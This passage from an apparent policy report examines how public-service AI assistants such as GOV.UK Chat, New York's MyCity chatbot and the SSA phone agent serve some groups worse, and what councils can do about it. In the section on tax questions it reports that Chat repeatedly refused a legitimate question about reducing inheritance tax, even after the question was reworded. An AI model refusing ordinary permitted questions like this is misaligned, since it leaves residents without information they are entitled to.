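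The app pilot covered more subjects but drew on a group that was narrower in other ways. GDS recruited through TestFlight, Apple's system for trying unfinished apps, which excluded Android users and people without a smartphone. GDS had allowed for up to 2,000 users and got 641. They were early users in nearly the strictest sense, because they installed a government app that was still being tested.

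GDS's summary of the pilots gives no results by age, disability, language or reading level. Researchers observed 12 people from three "user segments", which the summary doesn't identify. In March 2026, a minister answering a House of Lords question about Chat's effectiveness referred to structured user testing and independent evaluation but gave no breakdown either (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The transparency record lists a data protection assessment and two security reviews but no equality assessment, though GDS may have carried one out separately.

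Privacy is part of the explanation. GDS designed Chat to work without personal data, and the consumer group Which? reports that the government stores conversations separately from people's login identities. This protects someone who wants to ask about an unpaid tax bill without drawing attention to it. But the logs also don't record whether a failed question came from a 25-year-old or an 80-year-old, so to compare groups, GDS would have to recruit people who agreed to share such details.

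A trial would need many questions from people who read little to tell whether they get slightly worse answers than everyone else. If 5% of the 1,338 reviewed questions had come from this group, GDS would have had 67 answers to judge. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error on 67 answers is about 7 points, which is too wide to detect a small difference.

The pilots therefore have the same early-user problem for everything that depends on who is asking, including how people word questions and whether they can follow the answers. The problem is smaller for accuracy, because experts set the standard. GDS doesn't train the model on pilot users' feedback, so their preferences didn't directly shape it. Their questions still influence the service, because GDS studies conversations to decide what to fix, and those conversations don't include people who never open the app.

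### The launch in the app

The Government Digital Service (GDS) opened Chat to all users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and launched it officially on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions (GDS, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The app had 563,000 registered users in May (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026), so about 1.4% of them had tried Chat. The registered users are equal in number to roughly 1% of British adults.

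GDS had set a much broader aim in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), writing that "we're building this for everyone" who uses GOV.UK's existing products and channels.

The app requires iOS 16 or Android 10 or later, according to Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access*. An iPhone 8 is recent enough, so the main barrier is having no smartphone or a very old one. Users also need an account with an email address and password, but they don't have to prove their identity, which helps people without a passport or driving license. The Rural Services Network (2026), which represents rural areas, welcomed the tool but warned that unreliable mobile coverage and broadband could leave rural residents behind.

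Some people who can install the app can't use all of it. The Government Digital Service's *Accessibility statement for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes both versions as only partially compliant with the standard they must meet. Android users who navigate with an external keyboard, as some people with limited hand movement do, can't select individual links in Chat's answers. GDS relies on those links as a safeguard, telling everyone to check answers against the source. The screen also doesn't scroll to the part a screen reader is reading aloud when Chat gives a very long answer.

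GDS has postponed its target date for fixing the app's known faults three times, from July 2025 to October 2025, then June 2026, then September 2026. It added the problems with Chat to the list only when it set the June date. It has no immediate plans to prioritize the scrolling problem, which falls outside the accessibility regulations.

The website version is further behind. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service (GDS) expected to start testing ways to put Chat on the website later in the year. In May, when a reader asked about people without smartphones, GDS said it planned to "explore" a web version. GDS's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025), a guidance page since updated, still described Chat as an experimental tool in the app at the start of September 2026, and GDS does not seem to have launched it generally on the website. A web interface exists, but as of February 2026 departments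 used it for testing, according to GDS's *Support GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

The website and phone lines still provide official information, so Chat can reasonably start with the people who are easiest to reach. That would be harder to justify if Chat started to replace those services. The government says that some call centers take around 100,000 calls a day and that Chat could deal with up to half of the queries. If departments cut staff on that basis, the callers who still rely on the phone would be the people the pilots didn't include.

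GDS seems aware of the gap. In *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026), it put helping people ask their first question, especially people with little or no experience of AI, at the top of its list of improvements.

### Tax questions

Outsiders began testing Chat as soon as it launched, and several found mistakes about tax. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes tests by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which helps people who can't afford a tax adviser. Chat correctly explained that £5,000 of bank interest doesn't by itself require a tax return. But when the group asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, Chat answered no. In fact, the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could owe a lot of tax.

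The group also posed as someone with a pension of £33,000 and asked whether they had to "give you back my heating payment", meaning the winter fuel payment. Chat answered that they did not. The charge applies to anyone whose total taxable income exceeds £35,000, so that answer could be wrong if the person has other income. Chat then suggested checking the threshold and linked to the correct page. A confident reader would probably get that far, but someone who struggles with text might well stop at the first line.

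The question is also a good example of how people write to a government. The person gives one figure and doesn't know that another matters. Chat could have asked about other income, but it answered as if the pension were the person's only income.

LITRG's results suggest that accuracy on tax is below 90%, though LITRG used far fewer questions than GDS and probably chose some that it expected to be difficult. Other testers found similar faults. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) cites a report in The Times that the tax expert Dan Neidle got misleading answers about capital gains and the income limits for tax-free childcare. When Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, Chat repeatedly refused to answer, even after Which? reworded the question. Asked about rental income, Chat gave the main rules correctly but left out that landlords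 must choose between a £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses.

A satisfaction survey would be unlikely to catch these mistakes. The person with the house would probably have been pleased to hear that no tax was due, and would have learned of the error only months later. Which? notes that users remain liable for tax they owe and for any penalties. The tax authority may be bound by its own wrong advice if relying on it was reasonable, but Chat repeatedly reminds users to check its answers, which makes it hard to argue that relying on them was reasonable.

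Longer answers that include every condition also have drawbacks. The Open Data Institute, a British research group, tested general-purpose chatbots on questions about government services and found that some gave people too much unrelated information. When the researchers made the models answer more briefly, factual accuracy fell. GDS reports that Chat is more accurate than widely used consumer assistants on such questions, and its official sources may prevent some of this loss. Still, the result suggests that developers can't assume answers will stay as accurate when they are shortened.

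People who read another language better than English also can't ask Chat for a translation. Which? reports that the government left translation out because it can't yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate. That reason is defensible, but the omission means that the 90% figure applies to a service that some residents can't read.

### New York's chatbot for businesses

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot on Microsoft's cloud platform in October 2023 to help business owners. In 2024 two news organizations, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it and found that it recommended breaking the law. Vice's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot* recounts that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy for people on low incomes. Fortune's *NYC's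 AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged its answers were "wrong in some areas" but left it online.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* later found that the chatbot appeared unable to provide accurate or consistent information. The audit covered the whole MyCity program, which had cost $100 million by then. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to shut the chatbot down. He put its cost at around half a million dollars (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026).

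The failure was mainly one of accuracy, and there is no evidence that preference tuning caused it. But it shows what a trial can miss if it collects only users' opinions. The people with most to lose from these answers were tenants and waiters, who weren't using the chatbot. A landlord could have given a thumbs-up to an answer that led to someone losing their home. Even a perfectly representative sample of users would leave out the people affected by what users do next, and the city has duties to them too.

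The city learned of the errors from reporters, who had asked questions with known legal answers. This method needs no ratings and relatively few questions.

### Social Security's phone agent

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, uses an automated agent on its national phone line. The phone line is a closer test of universal service than an app, because callers reach the agent whether or not they were looking for AI. In September 2025, automation handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls, or 31%, according to AARP, an organization for older Americans.

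The Social Security Administration's official phone figures have improved. Its inspector general found that employees or automation served 68 million callers in the 2025 fiscal year, 65% more than the year before, and that the agency's published phone metrics were accurate (SSA Office of the Inspector General). In the fiscal year to April 2026, the national line answered 75% of calls, up from 48% in the same months a year earlier. The average time to answer fell from 20.3 minutes to 8.4, the agency told a senator.

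These figures measure how many calls the agency handled and how quickly, but not whether callers got what they needed. When a call ends with the automated agent, the problem may have been solved or the caller may have given up. KFF Health News describes a former Social Security employee who called on his son's behalf to ask how to avoid overpayments that the government might later reclaim. The agent kept giving stock answers to questions he hadn't asked, and he reached a person only after it seemed to malfunction. This is only one anecdote, but the caller knew the agency well, and most people would have been less persistent. Former officials told KFF that the agency had tested the tool under the previous administration and judged it not ready.

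Similarly, the wait times exclude callers who hang up or get a busy signal, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). If 70 callers got through after 20 minutes and 30 hung up after an hour, the published average would be 20 minutes, but the average caller would have spent 32 minutes on the line. People who find it hard to wait, such as workers on a short break, are more likely to be among the 30 who hang up.

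It isn't clear how much the phone agent depends on a preference-tuned model, so its problems are weak evidence about raters. They do show that measurements of a service that reaches everyone can still cover mainly the people who use it successfully.

Another American project avoided part of the difficulty by giving the assistant to staff, so claimants don't need a smartphone or any skill at writing prompts. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, found that it could make benefits advice more accurate, particularly from newer caseworkers. The researchers distinguished between staff with more and less experience, but not between claimants with different needs.

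### Energy suppliers

Households can't do without electricity or water, so a utility must serve customers who would never choose to talk to a chatbot. One of the best-known results comes from the British supplier Octopus Energy, whose chief executive, Greg Jackson, reported in 2023 that customer satisfaction was 80% for emails written by AI and 65% for those written by trained staff.

The 15-point difference is hard to interpret because the AI may have received easier questions, and customers who couldn't follow an email may not have rated it. Even a fair comparison of averages could hide very poor service for a few customers, such as those who depend on medical equipment at home.

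In May 2025, Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, issued guidance on the ethical use of AI. The guidance isn't binding in itself, so it doesn't require suppliers to publish how well an assistant serves each group of customers. However, suppliers' licenses already require them to try to identify customers in vulnerable situations and take those situations into account.

Suppliers have information that GDS lacks, because they keep registers of customers who need extra help for reasons such as age, illness or disability. Subject to data protection law, a supplier could compare how often its assistant solves problems for registered customers and for other customers. The comparison would miss vulnerable people who never registered, but it would include many who would never volunteer for a chatbot pilot.

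## What a public body can change, and what each change costs

Whether a public body rents or hosts its assistant's model partly determines what it can do for the people the assistant serves badly. A body that rents a closed model sends questions to the developer's computers and gets answers back. It can't see the preference data behind the model, and it can alter the training only through a fine-tuning service, if the developer sells one. A body that downloads an open-weight model can retrain it and adjust its internal activity as it answers, but must also handle hosting, security and upkeep, often for a less capable model.

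Both kinds of body control what surrounds the model, including its instructions, the documents it draws on, and what happens to an answer before a resident sees it.

### Instructions, official text and questions

Written instructions are the easiest change to make. The model receives them with every question, so a council can tell it to put the deadline first and use short sentences, then withdraw the instruction the next day if it causes trouble. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, well-chosen instructions reduced the worst group's loss by about 14%. But a model may not follow an instruction, and an instruction that helps weak readers can remove detail that others need.

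Drawing answers from official text can make them more accurate. The Government Digital Service (GDS) weights its search towards current and authoritative documents. If the passages it finds answer only part of a question, Chat gives a partial answer and points to the most relevant guidance. Better search was one of several changes that raised Chat's accuracy to 90%. Official text can't help when the guidance doesn't cover the question, and an answer that faithfully follows a confusing page may still be confusing.

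GDS also uses a model to sort messages into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that guidance can answer. A separate filter blocks inappropriate messages before Chat answers them. Filters like this can fail some groups more than others. Painter and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found text in dialect is disproportionately likely to be flagged as toxic. A council should check whose questions its filter blocks, because a resident whose question is blocked never receives an answer to rate.

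Clarifying questions, which GDS added after its web pilot, prompt residents for facts they left out. GDS's published results don't isolate the effect of these questions, and each one gives people another chance to leave. Suppose a question raises the share of right answers from 80% to 90%, but one person in ten gives up when asked it. Then 81% of people get a right answer (0.9 × 0.9), only one percentage point more than without the question.

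### A plain-language step

A council can have the same model or a second one rewrite each answer in plainer words. Guidroz and colleagues did this without training a model, so a public body that rents its model could do the same. Their search for the best instructions ran for 824 rounds on 123 short texts, and they then added four examples.

The overall gain in correct answers was about 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). Rewriting may help less with long answers. In a pilot with longer texts, the researchers found that the task could become finding information rather than understanding it, so they shortened the texts. A council would also have to shorten its answers, and check that it had not left out any condition or deadline.

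Automatic scores are a poor way to make that check. SARI and BLEU, two common measures, compare a rewritten text with versions that people wrote. *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation* (2025) warns that such scores do not directly show whether the intended readers will find a text clear or usable.

### Translation and dialect

Translation lets residents ask and read in their strongest language, but it doesn't supply local knowledge. *Pak3H* (2026) tests models in Urdu on ordinary tasks translated from English and on tasks about Pakistani customs, laws and institutions. Models with mostly English preference tuning did about as well on the translated tasks, but their win rates fell sharply on the local ones. Official documents could supply the missing facts, though the benchmark doesn't test this. A council would still need bilingual staff to check a sample of answers, because a mistranslated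 condition can read fluently.

For dialect, a public body that hosts its own model has an intermediate option between instructing the model and retraining it. Researchers can find a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes dialect from standard English, then strengthen that pattern as the model writes. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three annotators compared pairs of continuations of 200 posts and preferred the adjusted model's for their match to the dialect in 73% of pairs. The adjustment changed scores on general knowledge and mathematics by −1.5 to +2.5 points, which is within sampling error.

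This is good evidence that a model can keep to a dialect with little loss in its other abilities. But the annotators judged style, not whether answers were correct, and some speakers dislike chatbots that imitate them. It is therefore safest to offer the dialect as a setting that residents can turn on.

### Handing over to a person

An assistant can hand someone over to staff when they ask, when it fails twice, or when the stakes are high. None of the trials in the previous section measured how much these handovers narrow the gap between groups, but simple arithmetic shows what the effect depends on.

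Let *a* be the share of people who finish their task with the assistant alone, *h* the share of the others who reach a person, and *s* the share of those whom that person helps. Then

share who finish = a + (1 − a) × h × s

In an invented example, the assistant works for 80% of the majority and 60% of a minority, and staff solve 90% of the cases they receive. If everyone the assistant fails reaches a member of staff, completion rises to 98% and 96%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 2. If only half of those people in each group reach staff, the rates are 89% and 78%. But if half reach staff in the majority and only a fifth in the minority, the rates are 89% and 67%, and the gap widens to 22 points.

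Staff therefore have to be easiest to reach for the people least able to find out how. A phone number printed on the letter that prompted the question may be better than a link at the end of a chat. The main cost is staff time. If the minority are a fifth of residents, 240 of every 1,000 people will need help from a member of staff, and a council that has already cut its phone staff to pay for the assistant may be unable to provide it.

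### Retraining on local text

A public body that hosts its model can continue pretraining it on text from its own region. Khan, Saidani and colleagues did this for Québec French in *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), using 86.6 million tokens, which is very little by the usual standards. They froze three open models and trained only added parameters, under 1% of the total, on one or two V100 graphics cards. Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model, gained an average of 1.7 points on four tests of Québec French and 13 points on four tests of general French. All three models got worse at answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, by 2 to 19 points.

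*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Khan, Khoury and Kosseim, 2026), a more controlled follow-up, explains some of this unevenness. The researchers trained nine models on 30 million tokens each. After training on formal text, CroissantLLM, a small French–English model, improved from 27.5 to 35.7 out of 100 at matching Québec expressions to their meanings, while the two models with the highest starting scores lost 1.4 and 2.2 points. Training only on informal text, mostly forum posts and comments, made eight of the nine models worse at Québec expressions but all nine better at standard French ones. A public body that tested only in standard French would have concluded that this training had worked.

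Most of CroissantLLM's gain came from literary texts, and doubling the amount of mixed text added just 0.1 points. The researchers suspect that older books contain more of the traditional expressions in the test. If so, the gain may be of little use to someone writing to a tax office today.

CroissantLLM's score on the reading questions fell from 56.2 to 37.7. The test has equal numbers of yes and no answers, so on the measure used, random guessing scores about 50 and always giving the same answer scores 33. The model was therefore barely better than guessing at the start and probably gave mostly one answer afterward. The drop is a good reason to test reading separately, but it is weak evidence of how much a capable model would lose.

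When standard French made up half of the training text, the reading score recovered from 40.8 to 50.1 without any loss on Québec expressions, but the score for judging the tone of film reviews fell by 7.7 points. The average over four general tests hardly moved, so it showed neither change.

The training method also mattered in an experiment by Painter and colleagues, which used about 20 million tokens. On a general reasoning test, a Qwen model fell from 70.0 to 55.9 after the extra pretraining, then reached 74.2 after further training that ended with DPO. Llama started at 46.5 and finished at 48.0 with DPO, but at 30.7 with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO.

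Developers can also train on example conversations in dialect. In *DialectLLM* (2026), training two open models on about 365,000 synthetic samples raised their accuracy on the opening turn of a conversation from 30% to roughly 90%. On one of the two tasks, a tenth of the data was enough to reach 93%. But the same software produced the training and test conversations, so the models may have learned the software's version of a dialect better than the dialect people speak.

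### Retraining on local preferences

In *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) built 31,060 training pairs about customs in 22 Arab countries, such as business dress and public affection. An AI judge scored the models' answers from 1 to 5. On Arabic prompts, DPO raised the average for Jais, a 7-billion-parameter Arabic model, from 3.54 to 4.31. The average for a Qwen model of the same size rose only from 3.98 to 4.02, and its score for literacy fell.

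Three stronger models without this training averaged between 4.58 and 4.77, higher than every tuned version. Many public bodies may therefore do better to buy a stronger model than to tune one locally, as long as the stronger model meets their rules on privacy and hosting.

Speech recognition shows a similar pattern. *Itgan at NADI 2026 shared task* (2026) reports tests of OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of mixed Arabic dialects. Training a smaller version on 2,537 local clips cut its word error rate from 60.0% to 55.5%, while a larger version reached 57.2% with no local training. Training the larger version on local clips lowered its rate to 51.8%, still far too high for a benefits line. The team finally retrained on every clip it had, including those set aside for testing. This lowered the error rate by about one more point but left the team unable to test the final model on its own data.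 A council should permanently keep some recordings out of training so that it can test its models.

Changing whose preferences a model is trained on has a measurable but modest effect. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and tuned seven open models on different groups' ratings. The models' toxicity or emotional awareness changed by 3 to 5 percentage points when the ratings came from women rather than men, liberals rather than conservatives, or Black rather than White participants.

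How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, averaging the ratings by 0.229, and taking a majority vote by 0.158. Keeping every rating also supplies more training examples, but averaging did almost as well with only one per answer, so most of the benefit seems to come from recording how strongly people felt, which a council can ask about at almost no cost.

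Ali and colleagues tuned models only for toxicity and emotional awareness. People aged 51 to 60 rated the answers less helpful than the youngest participants did, but the researchers did not tune any model on older people's ratings of helpfulness, which is the experiment a public service would most want to see.

Local tuning may also make no noticeable difference. *The urban right to AI* (2026) reports on an image generator tuned with residents' preferences about public space. Annotators favored the tuned version in 700 comparisons and the original in 300, but were neutral in the other 1,100. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) links fine-tuning on cultural data to closer agreement with a population's views, but also to less diverse answers, which could serve a group's less typical members worse.

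### What retraining costs

Computing is a small part of the cost. The Québec team trained Llama 3.1 8B on its text six times, split into overlapping pieces that roughly doubled the number of tokens, so the model processed about a billion tokens in total. At six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a common rule of thumb, this takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. A GPU that performs 40 trillion operations a second would need around 350 hours, which would cost about $1,000 at an assumed $3 an hour.

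Human judgments cost far more. At Lambert's prices of roughly one to ten dollars each, 15,000 preferences might cost $15,000 to $150,000. The experiments above largely avoided this expense. Liang and colleagues had Google's Gemini write pairs from sources such as travel blogs and embassy advice, and human reviewers rejected about 15% of the English candidates. Painter and colleagues used 11,800 to 18,400 pairs per dialect. Software made these pairs by rewriting existing answers in dialect and marking the standard English originals as the rejected answers, so no speaker of the dialect had expressed those preferences.

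The reward models that Yang tested would be unreliable for judging dialect if a council used them to choose its training examples in the hope of saving money. Their preferences between dialects varied by task, and they gave higher scores to isolated words found only in African American English than to those found only in standard English.

The body must also repeat the retraining whenever it adopts a new base model. Painter and colleagues add that the cost grows with each dialect, because a service must know which one to use for each person. Local data can also have an early-user problem. The Québec researchers acknowledge that their text overrepresents younger, urban people who are active online, and underrepresents rural, older, Indigenous and immigrant speakers.

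### Terms in the contract

A public body that can't retrain a model can refuse to buy it without evidence. After the *Bridges* judgment, a British authority can't use a supplier's confidentiality as an excuse for not checking for bias. For high-risk systems, Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires the instructions for use to cover, where appropriate, performance for the specific people or groups the system is meant for. A system that decides who is eligible for essential benefits is high-risk. One that only explains the rules probably isn't, but a council could still adapt the Article 13 wording for its contract.

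Such a contract could require the supplier to:

- report how many people in each named group completed each task, with the number tested and the margin of error
- repeat the tests before replacing or updating the model
- let the council run its own tests and publish the results

Separate results for each task matter because an average can stay flat while reading gets worse, as happened in Québec. It also matters to repeat the tests, since the model can change completely, as it did when GDS moved from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's between its two large pilots.

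Feedback buttons are a weak substitute for these tests. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, reviewed 32 products with eBay and found that feedback tools were often hard to find, used unclear terms and gave users little reason to respond. The AI Act also requires suppliers of high-risk systems to collect performance data after launch, but a supplier that relied on such buttons would learn little about people who never found them.

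The main cost is the testing, which suppliers will charge for. A small council also has little power to insist on it, though several councils buying together would have more. Nobody seems to have compared services bought with and without such terms, so the case for them rests on reasoning rather than results.

### Learning each person's preferences

A service could learn what each person prefers instead of choosing whose preferences to average. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that averaging produces a model for an average user who may not exist. A model that adapted to each person could serve people with unusual preferences better without making the majority worse off.

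Developers can already personalize a model by placing a user's earlier conversations in the prompt or by training a small set of added parameters for each user. Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of these sets from one graphics card, and also cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a test of personalized text.

A public body owes two residents with the same case the same information, which makes personalization difficult. Gârbacea would let tone, length, format and language vary but keep facts and safety information the same for everyone, with extra safeguards for sensitive subjects. This division is sensible but hard to maintain, because shortening an answer can change its content. The Open Data Institute found that chatbots became less accurate when it made them answer more briefly. A resident who prefers short answers might not be told about the right to appeal.

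Privacy is another difficulty. Gârbacea acknowledges that a system can infer someone's health or finances from apparently harmless preferences, and proposes collecting less data and letting people inspect and delete their profiles. But a resident who needs a benefit may not feel free to refuse a profile. Profiles could also make answers worse, as some user biographies did when Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested Claude 3 Opus.

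Personalization helps new users least. Until the system has data on them, they get the default, which other people's preferences shaped. Gârbacea treats this lack of data as an engineering problem that developers can solve with a few well-chosen questions, but people in GOV.UK Chat's web pilot asked an average of 2.4 questions each, and someone who renews a permit once a decade will have no useful history. A council could get much of the benefit by offering everyone a choice between a short answer and numbered steps, without keeping a profile.

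### A test by group

Before paying for any of these changes, a council needs to know which groups the assistant fails. It could give people realistic tasks with known answers, such as finding out what they must send to renew a permit and by when. Staff would mark whether each person succeeded without knowing which group that person belongs to.

The formula for comparing plain and ordinary answers also works for comparing two groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point gap, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the council needs:

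| Completion rates in the two groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 291 |
| 75% and 65% | 326 |
| 70% and 60% | 353 |

A reasonable target is 300 to 400 people per group, which allows for dropouts. Comparing several groups with the majority requires more people, because each comparison adds a chance of a false alarm. With five comparisons, the council could lower the risk of a false alarm in each to 1%, which would raise the number in the first row from 291 to about 430. Recruiting whole literacy classes would also raise the number needed, because classmates tend to resemble one another.

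A random sample of users would include too few people from small groups. Among 1,000 users, a group that makes up 2% would have about 20 members, and comparing them with the other 980 would reliably detect only gaps of at least about 27 points. The council would need a random sample of 15,000 to include about 300 of them. Recruiting 300 directly, through disability organizations, community groups or housing offices, is much cheaper, though the council would then have to weight the results when estimating an average for the whole public. Direct recruitment can also reach people who have never used the assistant.

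If the test finds no gap, there may still be one. With 300 people in each group and completion near 75%, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, so the council should publish that margin with the result.

A gap may also predate the assistant, because some groups probably struggle with the website and the phone line too. To find out whether the assistant widened the gap, the council would assign half of each group to the old service. Detecting a 10-point change in the gap would take almost 600 people in each of four sets, or about 2,350 in total. That is four times as many as a simple comparison needs, so a single council might reasonably settle for the simple comparison and leave the larger test to a national body.

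### The options compared

The last column rates the evidence that each option would narrow a gap between groups in a public service. This evidence is often weaker than the evidence that the option works at all.

| Option | Who controls it | Gap it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Any public body | Missing content, tone, length | Moderate; AI judges scored simulated users' answers |
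| Answers from official text | Any public body | Factual errors | Good for accuracy overall; no results by group |
| Clarifying questions | Any public body | Incomplete or ambiguous questions | Weak; no separate measurement |
| Plain-language rewriting | Any public body | Difficult wording | Good for fluent readers; weak for those who read little |
| Translation | Any public body | Limited English | Weak, especially for local rules |
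| Adjusting internal activity | A body that hosts its model | Replies that drop the user's dialect | Moderate for style; none for accuracy |
| Handover to a person | Any body with enough staff | Any failure the resident or the assistant notices | Plausible; no measurement by group |
| A stronger base model | Any public body, within its budget | General errors, some local knowledge | Good for average quality; mixed for gaps |
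| Fine-tuning on dialect text or recordings | A body that hosts its model | Local expressions, speech recognition | Moderate for weak models; poor for strong ones |
| Fine-tuning on local preferences | A body that hosts its model | Tone and local customs | Moderate on AI-judged tests; none for completed tasks |
| Contract terms on testing | Buyer and supplier together | Gaps that nobody has measured | No direct evidence |
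| Personalization | The supplier, or a body that stores user data | Differences in individual taste | Moderate for users with a history; none for first-time users |
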